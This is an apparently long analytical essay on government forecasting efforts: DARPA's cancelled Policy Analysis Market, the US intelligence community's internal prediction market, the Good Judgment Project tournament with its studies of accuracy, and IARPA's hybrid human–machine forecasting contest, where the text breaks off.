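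DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), issued the same day, gave the director's reasons. He said FutureMAP had faced "daunting technical and market challenges": whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the market. Both problems were serious, but Net Exchange had been running experiments on manipulation from the start, so neither was new, and neither explains why DARPA cancelled the programme that Tuesday. The director also described the aim as predicting and preventing terrorist attacks, which was much closer to the senators' account than to Hanson's. The cancellation also covered Neoteric's half of the programme, although its demonstration markets had used play money to forecast the return of SARS and the colour of the government's terrorism alert.

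In November, Route Fifty's *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life* (2003) reported that Net Exchange planned to continue alone, with a private launch the following spring.

### The objections and the replies

Many critics thought it wrong for a government to let people profit from deaths. Hanson told Nextgov, in *DOD's misguided bet on the future*, that the site would have limited each bet to $100 and covered whole countries, not single attacks. His reply addresses the objection to bets on assassinations but not the objection to bets on casualty figures, since a low limit won't reassure someone who objects to any bet on soldiers' deaths. Looney, an economist at the Naval Postgraduate School, pointed out that oil traders already profit from violence in the Middle East. Customers of Tradesports, an Irish betting site, did too, and about $1.5 million changed hands there before the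 2003 invasion on whether there would be a war. But neither was a government project, and because the objection is about what a state should sponsor, a record of accurate forecasts could not answer it.

Wyden feared that Al Qaeda would raise money by betting on its own attacks, and Daschle feared that traders would commit violence to win their bets. The designers have the stronger case here, because the profits would have been small. At the website's sample price of 23 cents, $100 buys about 435 contracts on the fall of Jordan's king, for a profit of $335 if he falls. A plotter could make far more by selling airline shares short. Looney adds that if plotters did bet, the price would rise and the Pentagon would have got a warning for little money. The weak point was anonymity, since one person might have opened many accounts.

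An enemy might also have placed misleading bets, a point Dorgan pressed in *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), a letter to the *Washington Post*. Looney's answer is that people who trade on false rumours lose their money and drop out. This holds for manipulators who want to make money, but a foreign intelligence service would gladly lose a few thousand dollars to hide an attack. The usual remedy is for better-informed traders to bet heavily against the false price. PAM's limit on bets, which protected the market from profiteers, would have prevented this and left the market more exposed to deception.

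Enemies can also read a public price. If the price of a contract on a coup jumps, the conspirators can see that someone has talked. Traders will also allow for how officials respond to the price. Suppose that an attack has a 40% chance of succeeding when nobody interferes, and that the authorities, once warned, stop three in four. Traders who expect this will pay only 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the attack succeeds, and an official who sees that price may conclude that there is little to worry about. Looney considers this a straw man, because PAM would not have listed events that the government could easily prevent. But those are the events for which warning matters most, and Looney himself concedes that PAM would have worked best on matters of general interest and been much less useful for immediate threats.

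Looney also made a criticism that the senators missed, which was that DARPA had relied on the theory that markets quickly absorb all available information. Many economists had come to doubt this by 2003. The theory's supporters liked to cite the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, when investors singled out Morton Thiokol, the maker of the faulty part, long before the official inquiry did. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investors sold shares in the company that then owned Thiokol, and the price fell by almost exactly the same amount as in 1986. This time suspicion settled on insulation from a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen only about 3%. If memories of the last disaster can mislead people trading shares in large companies, they can surely mislead a few hundred people betting on terrorism. Looney still thought the idea deserved a trial, with a public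 market for background questions and a closed one, among government analysts and a few invited outsiders, for threats.

The remaining objection is disgust. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, a reliable ally, would feel on learning that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow. This diplomatic harm was real, and more accurate prices would not have reduced it. Hanson blamed "unfortunate examples" posted on the website. The examples were unfortunate, but the team had chosen them while depending on Congress for money.

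### Did better-informed journalists like it more?

Hanson later tried to measure whether PAM's critics had been well informed. In *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, he compared the impression of PAM given by each of 396 media articles with six signs that its writer was well informed. These included the article's length, the publication's prestige, the time since the story broke and whether the article mentioned anyone with first-hand knowledge. He found that better-informed coverage was more favourable. According to a 2005 Econlib post, daily papers scorned the idea at first, and publications with longer deadlines were more favourable.

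This is decent evidence that the first reports were hasty, but weaker evidence that PAM was a good idea. The people with first-hand knowledge were mostly those who had designed the market or paid for it, so an article that mentioned one of them was likely to include a defence of it. Writers who returned to the subject weeks later may have done so because they had something contrary to say, and by then the programme had been cancelled and praising it carried no risk. Hanson was also assessing the reception of his own project. And a writer can explain the contracts at length in a prestigious magazine without addressing the objection to betting on casualties.

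### Poindexter and Total Information Awareness

FutureMAP belonged to DARPA's Information Awareness Office, which John Poindexter, a retired admiral, directed. Poindexter had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. His office's best-known project was Total Information Awareness, later renamed Terrorism Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. The market was not Poindexter's idea, as DARPA had chosen the market's contractors before he arrived in 2002 and his office then took over the programme.

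The connection explains much of the timing. Wyden had already written a law that barred the use of the surveillance technology without the approval of Congress. The Senate had voted to end all of the office's funding and the House had not, so negotiators from the two chambers were about to decide. Wyden told reporters that he wanted to "put the final nail" in the programme's coffin, according to Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003). On Tuesday, after the market was cancelled, he and Dorgan turned to the rest of the office. They were still calling for its closure after Poindexter resigned that week, according to *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program* (2003), published by Wyden's office. Many editorials were as much about Poindexter as about the market. Headlines in Hanson's list, *Press Coverage of the Policy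 Analysis Market*, include "Say goodbye to this admiral" and "Poindexter's Follies".

The director's notoriety doesn't explain everything. John Warner, a senior Republican with no stake in embarrassing the administration, called the proposal an "egregious error of judgment", and the sample screen would have shocked people under any director. A less notorious director might have had time to take the screen down and explain the real contracts, but probably couldn't have saved the programme. All the office's research was cancelled two months later, and FutureMAP would most likely have lost its money then even if nobody had seen the website.

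### War bets on private markets, 2025–2026

Private companies have since run prediction markets like the one DARPA abandoned, but without its limits on bets. In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who took part in the raid, had allegedly bet on Maduro's removal on Polymarket, one of these markets, and won more than $400,000 (ABC News, 2026, *DOJ arrests soldier who made $400,000 betting on Maduro's removal*). His trial was due to open on 7 December (Cohen, 2026, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*). His lawyers had asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that existing criminal law does not prohibit such wagers (The Yeshiva World, *CLASSIFIED BETS CASE*). *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (Oyer, 2026) describes other alleged insider bets tied to military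 operations and other sensitive decisions.

If the charges are true, Wyden was right that people would bet on secret knowledge of violence, though he expected them to be terrorists and the accused, Van Dyke, is an American soldier. The designers were right that a limit on bets matters. At PAM's $335 a win, Van Dyke would have needed about 1,200 accounts to make $400,000, more than the number of traders the website planned to admit at first.

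The case is a stronger objection to the argument that inside bets are useful because they reveal information. That argument holds when the insider belongs to the other side. Washington had planned the raid, so it could learn nothing from a soldier's bet on it, but Maduro's guards could have. Prosecutors say the market gave the events a low probability when Van Dyke placed his bets, which is why the bets paid so well (The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*). A low price before a secret raid doesn't prove the market was badly calibrated, but it gave outsiders little warning. If the bets had pushed the price up sharply, they could have endangered the men on the mission.

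ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026) reported that Polymarket responded by promising to monitor its traders more closely. In June the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed to curb contracts on war and terrorism (PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026)). When Dorgan had wondered aloud in 2003 whether the CFTC would regulate PAM, reporters had laughed. ReadWrite's *CFTC sends final prediction market rule to White House* (2026) reported that by late November the commission had sent the White House a final rule on which event contracts it may ban in the public interest. The Senate had meanwhile passed the DEATH BETS Act and sent it to the House. The bill would bar exchanges registered with the CFTC from listing contracts on war and death (Tupikova (2026), in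 *Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act on War and Death Contracts*). Because it applies only to registered exchanges, it would not affect a closed market played for points, like the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, or by itself stop such betting offshore.

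## The US intelligence community's internal prediction market, 2010–2020

In 2010, seven years after the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, American intelligence officials opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which outsiders could neither see nor enter. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) names two parts of ODNI as its founders, the office for analytic integrity and standards and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The market ran for about ten years and led to one of the few published attempts to test a crowd forecast against finished intelligence.

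### A closed market played for points

Cleared staff and contractors volunteered to trade on the agencies' classified network. They used points because money would have created conflicts of interest. Suppose a share pays 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by June, and the price is 40. An analyst who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 20 points on each share, and her buying pushes the price towards her estimate. If she is often wrong, she runs short of points and loses influence over later prices.

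This design avoided most of the objections that had ended the Pentagon's market. Nobody could make money from a death, terrorists could not trade, and enemies could not watch the prices. It resembled the closed market for government analysts that Looney had proposed in 2004. But secrecy made the participants less varied, since they had all passed the same security checks and often read the same reports.

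Samotin and colleagues cite an estimate that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, an average of 44 each, but only several hundred people took part frequently and regularly. The estimate comes from a 2018 presentation, so it probably leaves out the last two years. One of the regular participants, Marc Koehler, a former diplomat who had worked in the White House Situation Room, was at one time the market's top forecaster and also led a market for superforecasters, according to the podcast NonProphets (2019).

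Administrators settled most questions from the BBC, Reuters or the *Economist*, or from at least two independent reports, and they could void a question that had no clear answer. Traders therefore learned whether they had been right, which few writers of intelligence reports ever do. But points can also distort behaviour. A former official told Ciocca and colleagues that there was "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified market, without saying what kind. A trader who wanted a high rank could, for example, seek out questions that the news had all but settled, earning easy points but adding little to anyone's foresight.

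### Ninety-nine questions from forty-one reports

Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market with ordinary analysis in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. Because the reports expressed their forecasts only in words, Stastny and Lehner asked experienced analysts what probability each report implied. IARPA paid for the work, and Lehner later joined the agency as its head of testing.

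The researchers used 41 reports issued between October 2012 and May 2014 on more than 30 parts of the world. Some of the government's leading experts on each topic wrote the reports, and several agencies contributed to each one. The researchers looked for passages that made some kind of forecast and turned them into questions with a deadline and a test. In their invented example, a report assesses "with moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of internal violence, and adds that one group might confront another's militia. The resulting question is whether the two groups will have a clash before 1 January 2014 that kills at least 100 people within a week, including at least 10 on each side.

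The office that had produced the report could correct the wording. Of the final 99 questions, 71 had precise tests. The other 28 kept the report's vaguer language, so the market's administrators had to decide what had happened.

Each question then went two ways. The administrators posted it on the market, and some of a group of five analysts, who had not written the reports, read the report it came from. Each reader gave four probabilities in a fixed order:

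1. a personal forecast, before opening the report
2. the probability that the report implied, ignoring the reader's own opinion
3. the probability that the report implied in the light of events since its publication
4. an updated personal forecast

The five readers were busy, so most questions had two or three of them and 16 had only one. The researchers compared each reading with the market's price on the day the reader submitted it.

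The market was more accurate, with an average error (the absolute difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.302, against 0.416 for the probabilities that readers took from the reports. Its advantage was similar for precise and vague questions and far too large to be due to chance. This measure is flawed because it rewards overstatement. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely expects an error of 0.42 if they forecast 30%, but only 0.30 if they forecast 0%. But Stastny and Lehner got essentially the same result with Brier scores, which don't have this flaw.

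The market's traders had the advantage of more recent news, since they started work between 13 and 237 days after the report came out. But the market's lead shrank as the delay grew, from 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50, whereas it should have grown if newer information explained it. The readers' third estimate, which took account of recent events, also lowered the reports' error only to 0.394. Recent news can therefore explain at most part of the lead, though 24 questions with long delays are too few to show why the lead almost vanished there. Some traders may also have read the reports, in which case the market price already included the experts' work.

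Both sides predicted far too many events. The following counts come from the percentages that Stastny and Lehner published.

| Forecast | Market: questions | Market: happened | Reports: questions | Reports: happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 33 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| 20–40% | 35 | 4 | 29 | 1 |
| 40–60% | 10 | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–80% | 15 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 80–100% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Only about a quarter of the events that the market put at 60–80% happened. The market did well at the extremes, where all six events it put above 80% happened and only one of the 33 it put below 20% did. The readers understood the reports as giving a less than 20% chance to four events that later happened.

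Because only 18 of the 99 events happened, simple rules that give no warning of those events still score well. If every forecast is treated as the midpoint of its band, the market's Brier score is about 0.14 and the reports' about 0.22. By this rough estimate, the market did somewhat better than a rule of always forecasting 0%, which would have scored 0.18, and the reports did somewhat worse. Always forecasting 18% would have scored 0.15, but nobody could have known to choose that figure in advance.

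The study also found that readers agreed little about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, two readers of the same report inferred probabilities at least 50 points apart. Kent had found a 60-point spread among his own board in 1951. The study's reports all predate the official scale of 2015, which might have narrowed the range.

Reading a report did not reliably improve the readers' own forecasts either. They became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be chance. But in 37 cases a reader moved away from what the report seemed to predict, and 32 of those moves improved accuracy. Stastny and Lehner think these readers learned something from the report's account of causes that its forecast did not reflect. They may be right, but most of the events never happened, so a reader who lowered an estimate because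 a report seemed alarmist would usually have become more accurate without learning anything from it.

### Did the study measure the reports?

Mandel, the psychologist who had scored the Canadian forecasts, reanalysed the same data in *Too soon to tell* (2019). He thought the readers' numbers reflected the readers more than the reports. He doubted that anyone could write down a personal forecast, put it out of mind and then neutrally extract another from a long document. Readers' personal forecasts and the ones they extracted from the reports had a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Readers who forecast well themselves also extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports.

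He then calculated Brier scores for all the readers' estimates.

| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Report as interpreted | 0.252 |
| Report as interpreted, with recent events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

(These figures differ from the rough ones above at least partly because Mandel counted a question once for each reader.) The second row weakens the case for the market most. Analysts working alone were about as accurate as the market before they opened the report. They did worse only when they had to guess what someone else's prose implied. In Mandel's view, the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts who didn't trade on it, and had made the analysts' task harder.

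The last row puts the readers ahead of the market, which would be even more damaging, but the figure is hard to trust. Mandel gives its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores varied, as 0.355. That is almost the largest value possible for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.150, and it would mean that nearly every updated forecast was either exactly right or completely wrong. But Stastny and Lehner describe a reader who updated to 25%, and they found that forecasts improved only modestly after reading. There is probably an error in the data or the calculation.

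Mandel's other objections concern the fairness of the comparison. Traders choose which questions to answer, when to answer and whether to update, while analysts write on assigned topics to a deadline and must answer to their superiors for the result. People who volunteer for a forecasting market may also already be better forecasters. So even if the market were clearly more accurate, that would not show that pooling opinions was the cause. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts expressing probabilities in the official vocabulary and others in numbers.

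The correlation between the readers' interpretations and their own forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. A war that seems likely to a well-informed reader will often seem likely to the report's authors too, so even perfectly faithful readings would have matched the readers' forecasts to some degree. Officials, like the five readers, also have to work out the odds from the report's words. The study therefore holds up fairly well as a measure of what readers take away from a report, and the market did better on that measure. It is much less useful for judging how good the experts' own judgments were.

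Mandel's result depends on who the five readers were. Their average scores ranged from 0.145 for the best forecaster, who supplied 75 of the 258 estimates, to 0.362 for the worst, who supplied 33. An agency that always consulted the best forecaster would not need a market, but one that happened to consult the worst would do better to answer 50% to every question. The market scored 0.188 without anyone having to know in advance whom to trust, which is an advantage in an organisation that doesn't score its analysts.

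If individual analysts do as well as the market once someone asks them a precise question and requires a numerical answer, much of the market's apparent gain may come from asking questions this way. An agency could do this without running a market, as the Canadian managers did.

No official record of accuracy existed for either paper to use. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, report that the American agencies do not systematically check how their estimates turn out. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, had found that many people in the agencies resisted such checks and were content with critical review by colleagues. The market therefore competed with intelligence estimates whose accuracy was not systematically measured. The superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project,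 a rival outside the government whose accuracy was measured, reportedly beat the market.

### Nobody's job to run it

A market like this needs permanent staff to write questions that officials care about, define terms such as "lethal confrontation", settle the answers and keep enough traders interested. In Washington, different offices usually decide whether to fund an experiment and whether to keep it running permanently.

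The National Intelligence Council, the natural transition partner, initially took on the work of getting the market's forecasts into analysis but later handed management back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a mature service fell outside their mandate to research and develop new methods. Samotin and colleagues base this sequence on one interviewee and do not date the handovers. A biography from about 2019, *Dr. Seth Goldstein*, is consistent with the account. It describes an IARPA programme manager who co-managed the market alongside a research programme on combining human and machine forecasts, two public contests and a programme on learning from past events. Funding for the market ran out in 2020. The research on human and machine forecasts finished in May that year, according to IARPA.

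Government researchers call this gap the "valley of death". Ciocca and colleagues, citing Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, write that the offices that buy technology want it more mature than the offices that fund research are willing to make it. A promising prototype may therefore get no funding for the last stage of development. The prediction market had a somewhat different problem, which was that it lacked an owner. It had worked for years, with thousands of users, and IARPA let go of it because it was finished. Two of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed said that no agency is responsible for putting new analytic tools into use across the whole intelligence community.

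IARPA's position is easy to defend, because a research agency that keeps every successful project running soon has no money for new ones, and its managers are hired to design experiments. The Council's position was also defensible, although no public record gives its reasons. It is a small body with estimates to write, and when it gave up the market it may have had no evidence that the prices were better than its own judgments. Stastny and Lehner did not publish their comparison until 2018, two years before the funding ended, and Mandel challenged it the following year. ODNI, which both bodies belong to, is harder to defend because it did not settle the matter between them. It could have given the market a permanent budget, or commissioned the fair trial that Mandel described and closed the market if it lost.

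Ciocca and colleagues add two reasons why American forecasting programmes have tended to stall. Some programmes advanced the science without a clear user in mind, and a probability is less tangible than a stealth aircraft, so officials find it harder to see what they have paid for. The first reason applies only partly here, because the market's many traders came from the agencies that were supposed to use its prices. However, taking part did not oblige anyone to put a price in a report.

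### Ten to twenty citations

The only public figure for how often analysts used the market's forecasts is an estimate that 10 to 20 finished intelligence products cited them over the market's whole life. Samotin and colleagues attribute this estimate to one person, whom they call Interviewee 25. Their introduction presents it more firmly, attributing a rate of roughly two products a year to "the interviews", but that rate is the upper end of the same person's estimate spread over ten years.

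The interviewee seems to have known the market well, and the figure fits what others told the researchers about how little the platform mattered to intelligence reporting. But the figure is one person's anonymous recollection, and nobody outside the government can check it because the products are classified. The true number could be several times higher and still be a tiny share of what the agencies published in a decade.

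Citations may also understate the market's influence. An analyst who saw that the price was far from her own estimate could have reread the evidence and changed her draft without mentioning the market. The same interviewee thought analysts might have used the forecasts more if they had been easier to cite under the rules for finished estimates, which require writers to document how they reached a conclusion. A price does not show how traders reached their conclusions, because it combines the trades of people who may have had different reasons or none, and the platform did not systematically collect their reasons.

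## The Good Judgment Project and the US forecasting tournament, 2011–2015

While cleared staff traded points on the classified network, IARPA was also funding forecasts by people without access to classified information. In June 2010, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010) invited research proposals for better ways to get probabilities from many intelligence analysts and combine them. In practice, most of the forecasters were volunteers from outside government.

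Five university-based teams competed in four annual tournaments between 2011 and 2015. IARPA set more than 500 questions, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Others dealt with oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). IARPA used the simple average of a control group's forecasts as the benchmark.

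The official measure was the Brier score, averaged over all the days a question was open, so forecasters got better (lower) scores by being right early. Suppose two people start a 100-day question at 50% and later move to 90%, and the event happens. The one who moves after 10 days scores 0.034, and the one who moves after 50 days scores 0.13.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament every year by a wide margin. It also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported the results of the first two years. The project started with 2,246 people, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Each needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of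 psychological and political tests. Forecasters competed in public rankings, but accuracy did not affect their pay, which was $150 for the first year for those who answered enough questions.

Some volunteers took a training course that lasted about 45 minutes. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average the estimates they found in polls, models and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence. An alternative course on imagining different futures also improved forecasts, but by less.

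The project also varied how much the volunteers knew of one another's views. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25 people who shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. The teams did best and those who worked alone without seeing others' forecasts did worst, even though people who never talk make independent errors that tend to cancel out when averaged.

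After the first year the project took the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, and put them in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year at three stages in the life of a question. (Mellers and colleagues used the doubled scale, so the scores here are half of theirs.)

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
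| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone began with an error score only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. In the middle two weeks, training cut the error by 8% for people working alone and by about 12% for teams. Working in teams cut the error by 18% for untrained people. Superforecasters' error was about a third lower than that of the trained teams.

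The project assigned forecasters to training and teams at random, so its estimates of the effects of training and teamwork are fairly solid. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because the project selected them and changed their surroundings at the same time. Mellers and colleagues reasoned that if the first year's winners had merely been lucky, they would have fallen back toward the average in the second year, and they didn't. But joining an elite team could have improved the lucky ones' forecasts enough to hide that decline. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in the ordinary teams. Frequent updating probably doesn't fully explain their lead, since they were already well ahead in a question's first week.

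Forecasters with good habits could still score badly when something unlikely happened. One question asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained forecasters working alone. An official worried about a naval clash would probably not have learned much from the right answer either.

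### Pushing the crowd's answer away from 50%

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the formula the project used as its last step to combine forecasts. The formula gave less weight to old forecasts and more to those from people who had been accurate or had put in more effort. It averaged the odds rather than the percentages, then raised the result to a power estimated from past data. A power above 1 moves the combined forecast away from 50%.

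Take three people of equal weight who give 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The geometric mean of these is the cube root of their product, 14, which is 2.41, or a probability of 71%. If the power is 2, the odds become 2.41² = 5.81, and the probability is

5.81 / (1 + 5.81) ≈ 85%.

The crowd's forecast is now higher than any individual's, and Bayes' rule shows why this can be right. Suppose all three people started at even odds and each then found a different, independent piece of evidence. Someone who had all three pieces should multiply the three forecasters' odds, which gives 14 to 1, or 93%, the same answer the formula gives when the power is 3. If all three had read the same newspaper article, they would have only one piece of evidence, and the power should be 1. The estimated power is in effect a guess at how much each forecaster knows that the others don't.

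If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 85% scores 0.73, which is worse than the 0.50 for a forecast of 71%. The method also produces a probability that no participant believes, which would be awkward for an analyst who had to explain it to a minister.

Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best formulas were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "no" would have been correct on 82% of the questions used to compare the internal market with written reports. The margin over the control group is more informative. IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day* puts the project's lead over benchmark methods at more than 50%, and Mellers and colleagues report a lead of up to 60% over the control group's plain average. Either gain is large, but it came from the combination of people, training, teams and formula.

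### Did outsiders beat analysts with secrets by 30%?

On 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Mellers and colleagues repeated the claim in 2019, and Ciocca and colleagues gave a margin of 25–30% over the government's classified market.

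Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's methods, have since corrected the popular version of this claim. The study usually cited for it, by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager who helped run the internal market, and three colleagues, compared the project with that market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. But fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure must have come largely from somewhere else, and it is not clear where.

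The popular claim also misdescribes both sides of the comparison. The winning forecasts came from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters together, because the project had no separate market for superforecasters until the following year. The losing forecasts were market prices, not the judgments of an average analyst.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, makes the more damaging point that the volunteers' advantage depended on how their forecasts were combined. Goldstein's team also tested a prediction market made up of the project's own volunteers, and it was about as accurate as the internal market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. Their polled forecasts beat the internal market only after a formula weighted them and pushed the results away from 50%. Goldstein's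 team picked the best-scoring formula after seeing the results, which overstates its accuracy, although several other formulas scored within 2% of it.

The study therefore mainly supports using a well-designed prediction poll rather than a thinly traded prediction market. The agencies could have run such a poll among their own analysts on the classified network. Nobody knows how it would have scored, so the 34.7% can't be taken as the gap in skill between the two groups of forecasters.

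The result is still uncomfortable for the agencies because, when both groups used markets, volunteers with public information did about as well as traders with top-secret clearances. Secrets may add little to questions of this kind, or the traders may never have looked for any. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting policy, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble as a break from their own work. The choice of questions also matters, because IARPA could use only questions it was willing to show the public, which probably ruled out many on which intercepted communications would have helped most.

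The study provides no evidence about written intelligence because it included none. Stastny and Lehner found that the market beat the reports, and the project beat the market, but these results do not show that the project would have beaten the reports by even more. The two comparisons used different sets of questions, and the reports' probabilities were only readers' guesses.

### The cost of rounding to words

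The tournament also produced enough forecasts to test the criticism Kent had faced, that numerical probabilities are falsely precise. If the critics are right, the difference between 63% and 67% is noise, and rounding both to "likely" should not make forecasts less accurate. Rounding could even improve accuracy by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether rounding forecasts to verbal categories makes them less accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 of the project's volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal category and recalculated the Brier scores. On the official scale, for instance, 57% and 79% both become 67.5%. If the event happens, rounding improves the first forecaster's score and worsens the second's.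 Over many questions, rounding makes scores worse only if the finer distinctions carried information.

They tried four vocabularies. The coarsest has two categories, which is roughly what readers get from phrases such as "we judge". Another has three, for low, moderate and high confidence. The other two have seven categories each, with equal widths in one and the official scale's uneven widths in the other. The table shows the average increase in error for each vocabulary.

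| Group | Original Brier score | Official scale | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The critics were wrong, since every vocabulary lost information, and the best forecasters lost the most. The percentages for superforecasters are so large (a median loss of 142% with two categories) partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Extreme forecasts matter a good deal. Seven equal categories turn a forecast of 1% into 7%, while the official scale does much less harm because it has a narrow category at each end.

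But the table also supports the official scale fairly well. For most people, the scale added less than 1% to the error, too little for any official to notice. Mellers and colleagues concluded in 2019 that seven-point scales are "simply too coarse". That is true for superforecasters, but these figures make it hard to justify for anyone else.

The case for numbers is stronger than Friedman and colleagues' results suggest, because they assumed that a reader who sees "likely" thinks of exactly 67.5%, and real readers don't. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the odds of success at the Bay of Pigs at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. Analysts also don't always use the official scale. The key judgments of the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election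 used only levels of confidence and none of the scale's terms, which put them nearer the end of the table with the larger losses of accuracy.

The test offers no evidence about the value of precision in forecasts over several years, because the average forecast looked only 76 days ahead. The project also did not randomly assign some people to answer in words, so analysts who think in words from the start may lose more or less accuracy than the rounding suggests.

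### What the agencies took

Samotin and colleagues report that the project's training module circulated among intelligence analysts, but none of the 25 people they interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from the prediction polls into finished intelligence.

The training was the easiest part of the project to accept because it takes under an hour, needs no permanent staff and leaves analysts in charge of their own reports. It reduced error by about a tenth, one of the smaller effects in the project's experiments, among volunteers whose forecasts were then scored. Analysts who take the course and return to writing unscored prose may gain less.

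The rest of the method is harder to adopt. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions that will be settled in six to nine months, and then keep the top 2%. The internal market had only several hundred regular traders, and the top 2% of 500 people is ten. Their managers would have had to release them from their normal work to forecast on subjects outside their specialities. An agency could reasonably have hesitated to do this. It is less clear why no agency bought or borrowed the forecasts instead, since IARPA had already paid for them.

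### Pairing people with machines

IARPA's next contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, aimed to combine human and machine forecasts to test whether statistical models could improve crowd forecasts further. Its planners also hoped to save people's time for the questions where it was most useful. IARPA chose three teams in 2017, one of them led by researchers at the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, according to the school. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, describe a first trial that year with more than 150 questions.

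The main results come from a second trial, held between April and November 2019. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports them for the California team. The trial covered 398 questions and 1,085 people, mostly online workers who earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. About half of them were a control group that used a separate site with no charts or models. The California team randomly divided its own 547 people into those who saw charts of past data, those who also saw a model's forecast, and those who could adjust the model as well.

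Most of the models simply extended a series of past numbers, such as interest rates. This worked for fewer than half of the questions, because the rest had no such series.

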